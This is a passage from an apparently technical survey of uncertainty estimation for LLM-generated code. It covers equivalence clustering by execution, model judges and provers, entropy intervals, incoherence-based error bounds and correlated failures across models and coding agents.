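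These rates depend on the benchmarks' reference queries, many of which are wrong. Alrashed and colleagues reviewed 90 rejected references by hand and estimated that synthetic execution alone actually rejects about 59% of wrong queries and 4% of correct ones. The sample is small, and their 99% interval for the 4% figure runs from 2% to 9%.

The databases made up for synthetic execution could also be used for clustering, although the method itself does not compare samples with each other. Running ten queries on the same made-up database gives ten signatures without anyone having to predict the answer. This would avoid some of the errors the review found. In one case, the made-up database stored missing heights as −1, which distorted the average computed by a correct query. A few made-up databases still cover far fewer cases than SpotIt's search, which considers every database up to a size limit.

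### Why entailment models merge most programs

The original work on semantic entropy clustered answers with an entailment model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", go in the same cluster if each implies the other.

Clustering with an entailment model fails on code. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the model put all eleven programs into one cluster for over 80% of the Python and SQL requests. It had been trained on pairs of English sentences, and two programs for the same request share most of their words, so the model probably treats them as two descriptions of the same task.

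The yes-or-no clustering discarded some of the information in the model's probabilities. A score based on the average probability that two programs do not contradict each other reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL.

### Model-judged equivalence

Bouchard and colleagues replaced the entailment model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model, and asked it whether two programs are functionally equivalent. The first program starts a cluster. The model compares each later program with one representative of each existing cluster. The program joins the first cluster whose representative the model judges equivalent, or starts a new cluster if there is none. The researchers call the entropy over these clusters functional entropy.

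They tested five models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 problems, with one main program and ten further samples for each. Functional entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 on Python, 0.67 to 0.84 on SQL and 0.63 to 0.70 on Java. Two other scores that use the judge, the number of clusters and the share of samples equivalent to the main program, performed about as well. The best score was one of these three in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language, but two of those wins, both on Java, were by less than 0.005.

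For GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, Bouchard and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.859 for functional entropy, while He and colleagues report 0.607 for semantic entropy with a model judge. The two papers used different prompts and sampling settings, so the figures are not directly comparable. However, a gap this large suggests that results from one judge are a poor guide to results from another, and that He and colleagues' baseline was weaker than it needed to be. Their best execution-based score, 0.844, is close to Bouchard and colleagues' 0.859.

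### Checking the judge by running the programs

Bouchard and colleagues checked some of the judge's clusters by running the programs. On Python, all members gave the same outputs in 96% of clusters with at least two programs. On SQL, the figure was 93% to 97%, but they only checked whether the queries in a cluster were all correct or all incorrect, so two queries with different mistakes counted as a match.

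The share of consistent clusters is limited evidence about false merges. If a model writes ten equivalent programs, the judge gets a correct cluster just by answering "equivalent" every time. The share does not measure how often the judge separates programs that really differ, and that rate is what matters for uncertainty.

The prompt for Python and Java may also encourage false merges. It defines equivalent programs as giving the same outputs for the same inputs, but then lists "Minor variations in edge case handling" among the differences to accept. A judge could reasonably read this as an instruction to merge `>` with `>=`. If the test inputs contain nobody aged 60, running the programs would not reveal the difference. The SQL prompt is stricter and counts two queries as different if they return different results on at least one valid database.

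False splits were more common in the check. Among Python programs with identical outputs, the judge put 10% to 18% outside the main cluster for their group. For SQL, the figure was 42% to 45%. Both ranges are upper limits on the rate of false splits, and the SQL limit is looser because it assumes that all queries that passed the benchmark's test are equivalent.

The judge is not fully consistent either. One of the three scores does not depend on sample order, so it changes between runs only when the judge gives different answers about the same pairs. Over ten runs on 100 SQL problems, the AUROC of this score for GPT-4o-mini's queries ranged from 0.74 to 0.80. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead lowered AUROC by up to 0.07, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did about as well as the original judge.

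### Direct tests of equivalence judgements

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge program equivalence, using 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Some pairs differ only in variable names. Others come from compilers, which restructure a program without changing what it computes, or from programming contests, where two people solved the same problem with different algorithms. The best of 17 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

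Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of pair. It reached 91.2% when only variable names differed, but the best scores in the two hardest categories were 62.3% and 68.8%. Showing the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step barely helped. The tests date from early 2025. Models have since become far better at reasoning about code, so current judges would probably do much better.

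Li and colleagues found that models tended to call heavily restructured programs inequivalent even when they were equivalent, which matches the false splits that Bouchard and colleagues found. This bias would raise the uncertainty score for a request with several good algorithms, although every sampled program might be correct. Programs for the same request usually look alike, though, so a judge with a lenient prompt could also call two programs equivalent despite a small difference at a boundary.

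*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) introduces a related benchmark, CETBench, and reports that even simple changes to a program can mislead the models. The benchmark omits the task description, so a model sees only the code, and some pairs contain programs in two different languages. Judging equivalence is usually easier when clustering samples, because the programs share a language and the request is available.

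### Cost, errors and checkable verdicts

| | Running the programs | Asking a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Work for ten programs | 100 runs with ten inputs | 9 to 45 model calls |
| Time per task, He and colleagues | About 3 seconds | About 10 seconds |
| Typical false merge | No input reaches the difference | Judge overlooks or excuses it |
| Typical false split | Invalid input, or several valid outputs | Unfamiliar structure |
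| Verdict "different" | Anyone can rerun the input | No evidence unless the judge gives an input |
| Verdict "same" | Holds for the tested inputs | No guarantee |

The times exclude sampling the programs, which took about three seconds more. Whether judging costs more than sampling depends on the generator's price. Bouchard and colleagues calculated that ten extra Python samples from GPT-4o cost about 3.6 cents per request, while judging them cost 0.2 to 1.0 cents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the samples cost about 0.5 cents and the judging 0.9 to 5.0 cents.

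Running the programs requires a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage, and any libraries or data they depend on. This may be impractical if the code calls a private database or a payment service. A judge, by contrast, needs only the text of the programs. Bouchard and colleagues recommend execution where it is reliable and see functional entropy as the alternative where it is not.

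Bouchard and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using a judge to propose the clusters and generated tests on the doubtful pairs. If the judge must also supply an input that separates each pair it labels different, that claim can be checked by running both programs on the input. For the passenger programs, one such input is a list with one sixty-year-old, on which `>` returns 0 and `>=` returns 1. A verdict of "equivalent" comes with no such input, so it still needs a proof or a search for counterexamples.

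## How wrong or missing equivalence verdicts change an uncertainty score

An uncertainty score needs a decision on every pair of sampled programs, but checkers get some pairs wrong and leave others undecided. In an invented example, a model writes ten SQL queries for one request. A prover sorts them into four groups of equivalent queries: A with four, B with three, C with two and D with one. A bounded check finds databases showing that no two of A, B and D are equivalent. Neither tool determines whether C is equivalent to A, B or D.

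Ten queries make 45 pairs. Ten of these pairs lie within the groups, and six proofs cover them because equivalence is transitive. Three counterexamples cover another 19 pairs, since a database that separates one query in A from one in B separates all of A from all of B. The other 16 pairs all involve C, and they depend on whether C is equivalent to A, B, D or none of them. C can't be equivalent to two of them, because those two would then be equivalent to each other.

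| C is equivalent to | Cluster sizes | Entropy | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.280 | 0.70 |
| D | 4, 3, 3 | 1.089 | 0.66 |
| B | 5, 4, 1 | 0.943 | 0.58 |
| A | 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 | 0.54 |

With a threshold of 1.0 nat (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), the request goes to a reviewer if C is in its own group and passes if C is grouped with A.

### The effect of one merge or split

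If two clusters have shares p and q, merging them lowers the entropy by

p log((p + q)/p) + q log((p + q)/q)

and lowers pairwise disagreement by 2pq. Both amounts are positive, so a false merge never raises either score. A false split is the same step in reverse, so it never lowers them. Merging A and C, for example, lowers the entropy by 0.4 ln 1.5 + 0.2 ln 3 = 0.382 and pairwise disagreement by 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16.

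Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) study this drop in general in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*. They show that, up to a constant factor, Shannon entropy is the only measure whose losses add up over successive merges, combine linearly when distributions are mixed, and vary continuously. Their result extends to Tsallis entropies, a family that includes pairwise disagreement.

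Merging clusters does not lower every score that people call semantic entropy. It can raise the one Kuhn and colleagues use, which is the unweighted average of −log p over clusters. For example, with clusters of 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 1.936, and merging the two clusters of three raises it to 1.944.

If a clustering wrongly separates some queries and wrongly merges others, the effects on entropy can partly cancel. Suppose C is equivalent to A but a model judge puts it with B. The entropy is then 0.943, close to the correct value of 0.898. But B and C now form the largest cluster, so a system that returns a query from the largest cluster might return one from B, although A's behaviour is twice as common as B's.

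### The bias of each kind of checker

If tests or bounded checks are used to cluster programs, and every pair without a counterexample counts as equivalent, the only possible errors are false merges, which can make the uncertainty score too low but not too high. False merges can be common. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries return identical results on the databases that come with the Spider benchmark. Only 0.44% of those pairs, about three, still agreed on a larger suite of databases.

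Tests can also cause false splits if an input is invalid or a request allows several outputs. On BigCodeBench, He and colleagues found that comparing exact outputs separated programs whose outputs were different but valid. They instead grouped the programs by which conditions of the specification each one satisfied.

A prover has the opposite bias if every unproved pair counts as different. Its errors are false splits, so the score can be too high but never too low. Suppose all ten queries are equivalent but use a feature the prover doesn't support. It can't prove any pair equivalent, so the entropy is 2.30, the maximum for ten queries. A bounded checker that doesn't support the feature either, and treats undecided pairs as equivalent, gives 0. Both scores come entirely from the rule for counting undecided pairs.

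Treating timeouts as agreement is probably worst on difficult requests. Equivalence checks are more likely to time out on longer and more complicated programs, so this convention lowers the uncertainty score where the model is also more likely to make mistakes. Model judges sometimes call different programs equivalent and sometimes call equivalent programs different, so scores based on their verdicts are neither upper nor lower bounds on the score that correct verdicts would give.

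### Transitivity and chains of missing verdicts

If undecided pairs count as equivalent, C matches A, B and D, which do not match one another. Merging along chains of matches, as Sharma and David do, would put all ten queries in one cluster and give an entropy of 0, despite the three counterexamples. The most favourable valid grouping gives 0.898.

Chains also magnify isolated mistakes. Pairing each query in A with each query in B gives 12 pairs. If a judge wrongly calls 5% of inequivalent pairs equivalent, and its errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake on these 12 pairs with probability 1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%. One mistake merges all seven queries and lowers the entropy by 0.48.

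Comparing each new query with one representative per cluster, as Bouchard and colleagues do, limits the effect of a single wrong verdict. But Kuhn and colleagues, who use the same method, acknowledge that the clusters can then depend on the order of comparison. If we apply it to the ten queries and count undecided pairs as equivalent, the first query determines the result:

| First query comes from | Probability | Result | Entropy |
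|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | C joins A | 0.898 |
| B | 30% | C joins B | 0.943 |
| C | 20% | Everything joins C | 0 |
| D | 10% | C joins D | 1.089 |

The same ten queries with the same verdicts would pass the threshold of 1.0 in 90% of random orders and go to a reviewer in the other 10%.

If a prover shows that program A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A and C must also be equivalent, because equivalence is transitive. Applying this rule removes some false splits, where the prover failed to prove that two equivalent programs are equivalent. The same inference isn't justified when a tool merely found no difference between the programs in each pair.

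### Reporting an interval

Instead of guessing the missing verdicts, we can compute the score for every grouping that the known verdicts allow. This is our own deduction from the definitions above, not a published method:

1. Use proofs, and chains of proofs, to form groups.
2. Record which groups a counterexample separates.
3. Compute the score for every way of merging groups that keeps separated groups apart.
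4. Report the lowest and highest scores. Accept if the highest is at most the threshold, and send the request to a reviewer if the lowest is above it. Otherwise, do more checking.

For the ten queries, the entropy interval is 0.898 to 1.280. Further checks would not change the decision if the threshold were 0.5 or 1.5, but the current verdicts don't determine it for a threshold of 1.0, which lies inside the interval.

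The score is highest when all the proved groups are kept separate. Finding the lowest score is a problem called minimum entropy colouring, which *Minimum Entropy Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret, 2010) surveys. The task is to colour the nodes of a network so that linked nodes have different colours and the distribution of colours has the lowest possible entropy. Here, the nodes are the proved groups, weighted by size, and the links are the counterexamples. The problem is NP-hard, and even a good approximation is NP-hard to find in general. But ten queries have at most 115,975 groupings, few enough for a computer to try them all. In the example, there are 15 ways to group A, B, C and D, and only the four in the first table are consistent with the counterexamples.

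The table also shows that the next pair to check is C and A. If they are equivalent, the entropy is 0.898 and the request passes. If they differ, the next pair to check is C and B. A proof that those two are equivalent gives 0.943, so the request passes. A counterexample leaves 1.089 and 1.280 as the only possible values. Either one sends the request to a reviewer, so there is no need to check C against D. Starting with C and D would be a poor choice, because a counterexample there would leave the interval unchanged. If the checking budget runs out before the outcome is settled, the cautious choice is to send the reviewer the request along with the unresolved pair.

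The interval is reliable only if the proofs and counterexamples are correct. A false counterexample, like the 15 that SeQLean found for Calcite pairs, can exclude the true grouping. SpotIt catches such errors by running both queries on the proposed database in the real database system, as long as the business rules also allow that database.

### Graded similarity and noisy judges

Most published methods for uncertain equivalence produce a single number. Kernel language entropy, described in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), and Ren and colleagues' Code-MUE both compute the von Neumann entropy of a table of graded similarities.

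Entering 0.5 for every undecided pair in the example gives an entropy of about 1.08. This value lies inside the interval, and the request goes to a reviewer, but the value doesn't show that one proof could reverse that decision. A similarity of 0.5 also doesn't distinguish an undecided pair from two programs known to agree on half of their inputs.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, assume a judge with known error rates, which calls two answers equivalent with probability q + Δ if they have the same meaning and q if they don't. With each "equivalent" verdict counted as 1 and every other verdict as 0, the average of (verdict − q)/Δ over all pairs estimates Σ p² without clustering. For example, if a judge calls 90% of equivalent pairs and 20% of different pairs equivalent, then q = 0.2 and Δ = 0.7. If it calls 45% of the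 sampled pairs equivalent, the estimate of Σ p² is (0.45 − 0.2)/0.7 ≈ 0.36, so the estimated pairwise disagreement is about 0.64 instead of the uncorrected 0.55.

Entropy is harder to correct because it also depends on how often three or more answers share a meaning. Yu and Liu show that, with a weak judge, rare meanings are the main difficulty. If at most K meanings occur and s of them can be rare (with s at least 2), the best achievable squared error shrinks at the rate N^(−1/s), where N = n^K Δ^(2K−2) for n answers. With three rare meanings, halving the squared error requires N to be eight times as large.

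Real judges confuse some pairs of programs more often than others. They are probably more likely to miss a change from `>` to `>=` than to miss that a program reads the wrong column. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for three meanings. With some weak judges, two distributions with different entropies produce the same statistics on groups of up to four answers, even when the error rates are known. Telling those distributions apart takes groups of five. No method can estimate the entropy reliably if the judge is too weak for the number of answers.

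These results apply to large samples and assume that verdicts are independent once the meanings are fixed. Timeouts on C don't fit that assumption, because whatever stops a checker on one pair from A and C will probably stop it on all eight, so the repeated failures add no information. The same objection applies to *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025), which uses spectral clustering to remove a judge's errors. Spectral clustering groups items by the overall pattern of their similarities, which can work when mistakes are scattered among many correct verdicts. In the example, all 16 missing verdicts involve C, and no correct ones outweigh them.

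### Ten samples

Even with perfect verdicts, the score is based on only ten sampled queries. Suppose C belongs with A and the model produces the three behaviours with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true entropy is 0.898, but the entropy estimated from a fresh sample of ten queries would exceed the threshold of 1.0 about 15% of the time.

Small samples also bias the score downwards. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that this happens with both model probabilities and plain counts. A standard correction adds (k − 1)/(2n) for k clusters and n samples. It raises 0.898 to 0.998, just under the threshold, and 0.943 to 1.043, just over it. The lower end of the interval is therefore much less certain than its three decimals suggest. More samples would reduce this bias, but they would not settle whether C is equivalent to A.

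### What calibration can repair

Calibration, which here means choosing the threshold on tasks with known answers, can correct a consistent bias. If a prover's false splits add about 0.4 to every score, the fitted threshold will be about 0.4 higher, and the decisions will be much the same. The fitted threshold offsets the average error from using ten samples in the same way, so a threshold fitted to uncorrected scores should not be applied to corrected ones. Switching to a better checker also requires a new threshold.

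If a prover cannot read any of the ten queries, the entropy is 2.30 whether they are all equivalent or all different, so no threshold on the score can separate the two cases. An interval of 0 to 2.30 would at least show that the high score comes from missing verdicts.

The fitted threshold also depends on the mix of tasks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that a confidence score can be perfectly calibrated on a benchmark overall and badly wrong on one part of it. A threshold fitted on short queries that the checker can handle may fail on recursive ones it can't. Sampling settings can also affect the checker's accuracy. Kuhn and colleagues found that their equivalence check was right over 92% of the time at ordinary settings but only 61% of the time when they made the model's output much more random.

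The labels used for calibration can contain the same equivalence errors as the clusters. In their text-to-SQL experiment, Liu and colleagues sampled 50 queries per question and used the share in the largest cluster as the confidence score. They built the clusters and judged correctness on the same database, then chose a threshold meant to limit wrong answers to 10% of all questions. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two models, the rates of wrong answers were 20.0% and 17.2%. A wrong query that happens to match both the other samples and the reference on that database gets a higher confidence score and is also labeled correct.

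Using the larger suite of databases for the labels did not fix this, as the experts still rejected 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed it. Liu and colleagues also found that, in all 16 comparisons, a score based on agreement between results looked better when the labels came from the same databases used to build its clusters. They recommend evaluating such a score with labels from a different source.

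## What disagreement and agreement say about correctness

Even when every equivalence verdict is right, an uncertainty score measures only how the sampled programs relate to one another. Drawing conclusions about correctness from the score requires a further argument, which is much stronger when the programs disagree than when they agree.

### From a difference to an error

The argument from disagreement has three premises:

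1. Two programs give different outputs on some input x.
2. The task allows x as an input.
3. The task has exactly one correct output for x.

It follows that at least one of the two programs is wrong, although not which one.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound on how often a model is wrong. Let f* be the correct function, X a random input, and F and G two programs drawn independently from the model. Incoherence is then I = P(F(X) ≠ G(X)), and the error is E = P(F(X) ≠ f*(X)). If F(X) and G(X) differ, they cannot both equal f*(X), so

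I ≤ P(F(X) ≠ f*(X)) + P(G(X) ≠ f*(X)) = 2E.

The two probabilities in the middle are equal because F and G come from the same distribution, so the error is at least half the incoherence. The same proof works for whole programs if we replace "differ on X" with "differ on some allowed input". In the passenger example, pairwise disagreement was 0.46, so at least 23% of the programs are wrong.

Clusters give a better bound. The correct programs all behave alike, so they lie in a single cluster, and every program outside it is wrong. If the largest cluster has share p_max, then

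E ≥ 1 − p_max.

For the passenger programs, this bound is 30% instead of 23%. It is always at least as strong as the other bound, because 1 − Σp² ≤ 1 − p_max² = (1 − p_max)(1 + p_max) ≤ 2(1 − p_max).

| Cluster sizes | Half the pairwise disagreement | 1 − largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5, 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ten clusters of 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

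These figures hold exactly for the ten sampled programs, but they only estimate the bound for the model's whole distribution. A false merge can make the largest cluster too big, which weakens the bound but leaves it valid, whereas a false split can make the bound wrong. We therefore need counterexamples to separate programs, but we don't need proofs of equivalence to group them. In the last section's example of ten SQL queries with an undecided group C, at most six queries can be equivalent given the counterexamples, so at least four of the ten are wrong.

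There is no matching upper bound. If only the two passenger programs with `>=` were correct, the error would be 80%, and if none of the ten were correct, it would be 100%.

### How many errors incoherence revealed

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval's 164 tasks and on 426 tasks from MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. For each task, they sampled ten programs, ran them on 1,000 inputs from a fuzzer, and compared the outputs with one another and with those of a reference solution. Averaged over the models, incoherence was above zero on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where a model made any observed error. On tasks with no incoherence, the average error was 19% instead of 30% on MBPP, and 5% instead of 11% on HumanEval.

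The averages hide large differences between models, which an extended version of the paper lists in full:

| Model | Tasks with errors detected, MBPP | Tasks with errors detected, HumanEval | Average error, HumanEval | Average error when incoherence is 0, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 94% | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 65% | 75% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
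| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |

For Claude 4 Opus on HumanEval, a lack of disagreement among programs was almost no evidence that they were correct. DeepSeek-Coder R1 was nearly as accurate, but its errors were much easier to detect, so high accuracy alone does not explain this result. The Claude models' programs agreed with one another more often, including when they were wrong. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

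Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed any incoherence and by how many showed any error. The rankings correlated at 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, and they concluded that incoherence can reliably replace reference solutions when comparing models. But the incoherence ranking also depends on how much each model varies its answers. When they lowered GPT-4o's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.6 to 0.2, the share of MBPP tasks with detected errors fell from 71% to 54%. A developer could therefore improve a model's place in this ranking by making its output more repetitive.

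### The claim of no false positives

According to Valentin and colleagues, a detector based on incoherence "never produces false positives". This is true under their assumption that each task has one correct function, because an error of 0 then implies an incoherence of 0. Their experiments could not have contradicted the claim, because Valentin and colleagues counted every departure from the reference as an error, and whenever two programs differed, at least one departed from the reference.

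The claim is also about the model's error rate on a task, not about the particular program a user receives. The detector flags the passenger request because its incoherence is non-zero, but seven of the ten programs are correct, so a user who receives one of those seven is warned about a correct program.

Outside benchmarks, the premises can fail in several ways.

Programs can disagree because the request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks for the passengers "sorted by age", and five programs sort from youngest to oldest while five do the reverse. If the user wanted the youngest first, half of the programs are wrong, consistent with the largest-cluster bound. If either order is acceptable, none are wrong, because the bound holds only when the user wants one specific behavior. In both cases, a more capable model could not remove the disagreement without asking the user which order they want.

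Correct programs can disagree when a task has several acceptable outputs. If the request is to return any one passenger over 60, ten correct programs can return ten different people, so pairwise disagreement is 0.9 although the error is 0. Researchers often exclude such tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) dropped six problems for this reason in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, and Wei and colleagues consider only tasks with a single correct behaviour. Their results therefore provide little evidence about requests that allow several correct outputs.

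Correct programs can disagree on inputs outside the task. The fuzzer that Valentin and colleagues use can replace a random character in a string, so it can produce records like the earlier one with the age "6a", on which two correct passenger programs behaved differently. Wei and colleagues note a similar problem with symbolic execution, which may try a negative array length unless someone specifies that lengths cannot be negative.

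These cases can inflate the measured error as well as the incoherence. An average error of 30% on MBPP is high for such short tasks, and some of it probably comes from vague descriptions or from fuzzed inputs on which the reference solution's output is arbitrary.

### From agreement to correctness

SeQLean is based on the argument that two translations are unlikely to be wrong in exactly the same way. Gadgil and colleagues conclude that equivalence between them is "strong evidence for the correctness of both".

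Agreement between two translations is stronger evidence that they are correct when wrong translations rarely match. Suppose two translations are independently correct with probability 0.7, and two wrong ones match with probability s. Both are correct with probability 0.49, and both make the same mistake with probability 0.09s. If s = 0.1, about 98% of agreeing pairs are correct. If s = 0.6, about 90% are. If s stays at 0.6 but each translation is correct only half the time, the share falls to 62.5%.

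Even this calculation is too favourable, because it treats all requests as equally hard. Suppose a model behaves correctly almost every time on 80% of requests, makes many different mistakes on 10%, and makes the same mistake almost every time on the other 10%. If ten samples agree, the request is almost certainly not one that produces many different mistakes, so the probability that the shared behaviour is correct is 80/90, or 89%. A thousand agreeing samples would leave it at 89%, because more samples cannot distinguish requests the model consistently gets right from those it consistently gets wrong in the same way.

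For example, suppose an airline asks how many bookings its registered passengers have on average. Ten sampled queries all start from the `Booking` table. Some count the bookings of each passenger and average the counts:

```
SELECT AVG(n) FROM
  (SELECT COUNT(*) AS n FROM Booking GROUP BY passenger) t
```

The others divide the total number of bookings by the number of different passengers:

```
SELECT 1.0 * COUNT(*) / COUNT(DISTINCT passenger) FROM Booking
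```

With exact arithmetic, the two forms are equivalent as long as there is at least one booking and every booking names a passenger. A prover that handles averages could confirm this for tables of any size. All ten queries therefore form one cluster, and the entropy is 0. But they all leave out registered passengers who have never booked, because those passengers do not appear in `Booking`. If four people are registered, one with three bookings, one with one and two with none, every query returns 2, while the correct average is 1. Asking for both a fast and a readable query, as SeQLean does, would not help here, since either style can contain the same omission.

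In a real example from Wei and colleagues, the task is to remove numbers from the end of a list until the removed numbers include every integer from 1 to k, and to return the number of removals. For the list 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 and k = 2, the answer is 4. Three programs from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, counted only the removed numbers between 1 and k, so they returned 2 instead of 4. The programs were written differently but behaved the same, so their semantic entropy was 0.

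They also sampled six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem to measure how often wrong programs behave identically. Among the problems for which at least three programs were wrong, at least five of the six behaved identically and incorrectly in 49% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B, another small model. For these models, shared mistakes are too common to treat as unlikely coincidences.

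### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-launch decision program without communicating. On a million random inputs, several versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

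Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should be expected. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two independently written versions both fail on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If program versions failed independently, the rate at which two fail together would be the square of the average failure rate. They fail together more often than that whenever some inputs are harder than others. For example, if half of all versions fail on 2% of inputs and none fail elsewhere, the average failure rate is 1%. Independence predicts joint failures on 0.01% of inputs, but the actual rate is 0.5%, fifty times as high. The same reasoning applies to two samples from one language model, with requests in place of inputs. The samples are independent once the request is fixed, but they still tend to fail on the same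 requests.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening tests. Twenty-seven of these programs never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

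The main cause was one geometric mistake. The specification requires a program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but the smallest circle containing them can be much smaller. The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit in a circle of radius 2, while the circle through all three has radius 4.25. The faulty programs would report that they do not fit in a circle of radius 3.

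This mistake appeared across agent systems, and changing the programming language did little to prevent it. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs. Only 429 inputs caused joint failures overall, so at least 399 of them must have done so in all three languages.

A smaller group of failures came from the specification, which did not define how to measure an angle. Two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different results under the required rounding tolerance. The reference solution used one and some programs used the other, so these failures are more like the ambiguous requests above than programming errors.

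Two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong outputs, so joint failure is not quite the same as agreement. But programs that share a mistake, as they do here, will usually produce the same wrong output.

### Shared errors across models

If two models make different mistakes, sampling from both should expose errors that either model alone would repeat. Most large measurements of shared errors use multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. More accurate models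 shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for the models' developers and architectures. They report that Goel and colleagues, in concurrent work using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

More recent results are also discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

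But complete agreement on a wrong answer may still be rare across many models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. There were only seven on which at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer.

A program can be wrong in far more ways than an answer to a question with three wrong options, so two wrong programs are less likely to match by chance. Nogueira and colleagues studied 224 programming-contest problems with 12 models and five languages. After removing programs that failed three basic tests, they found that 66% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than independence predicts, rising to 72% on boundary cases. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found that stronger models had more distinct failure patterns. The two findings are compatible because Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same tests, while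 Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Combining models and varying the prompt

Wei and colleagues propose ensemble semantic entropy, which samples programs from several models, averages the models' cluster shares and computes the entropy of the result. This equals the average entropy of the individual models plus a term for how much the models differ. If all of Qwen3-8B's programs make one mistake and all of GLM4-9B's make another, each model has an entropy of 0, but the ensemble has an entropy of 0.69. If both models make the same mistake, the ensemble's entropy is also 0.

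Mixing the two models reduced unanimous errors. With three programs from each, 6% of the failed problems had a dominant cluster, compared with 31% and 49% for the models alone.

The correlation between entropy and correctness improved less clearly. It was −0.67 for Qwen3-8B alone and −0.74 for the pair, but GLM4-9B alone also reached −0.74. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, adding a smaller model from the same family made no difference.

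For abstention, the gains were larger. The researchers chose thresholds that would accept 5% of the wrong programs and measured how many correct programs they accepted:

| Model | Added model | Correct programs accepted, alone | Correct programs accepted, pair | Wrong among accepted, alone | Wrong among accepted, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 40% | 72% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18% | 49% | 11% | 4% |
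| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 41% | 60% | 2% | 1% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. The paper's table labels those figures as results for a 10% acceptance rate for wrong programs, but they fit only the 5% rate. The headline 53% improvement in accuracy is a relative increase, from 0.41 to 0.63 for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

For Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B alone, the share of correct programs accepted at the 5% rate is almost exactly half the share at the 10% rate. This suggests that the paper interpolated the figures because no threshold on the single-model score could reach the 5% target. Even the strictest threshold, an entropy of 0, would then have accepted at least 10% of the wrong programs.

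Voting gives another measure of how much variety helps. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if programs failed independently, then measured how much of that gain appeared in practice. It was 44% with five programs from different models and 24% with five from the same model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, with 44% for mixed prompts and 42% for a single one. The three prompts asked for a program directly, asked for step-by-step reasoning first, or asked for an unconventional solution.

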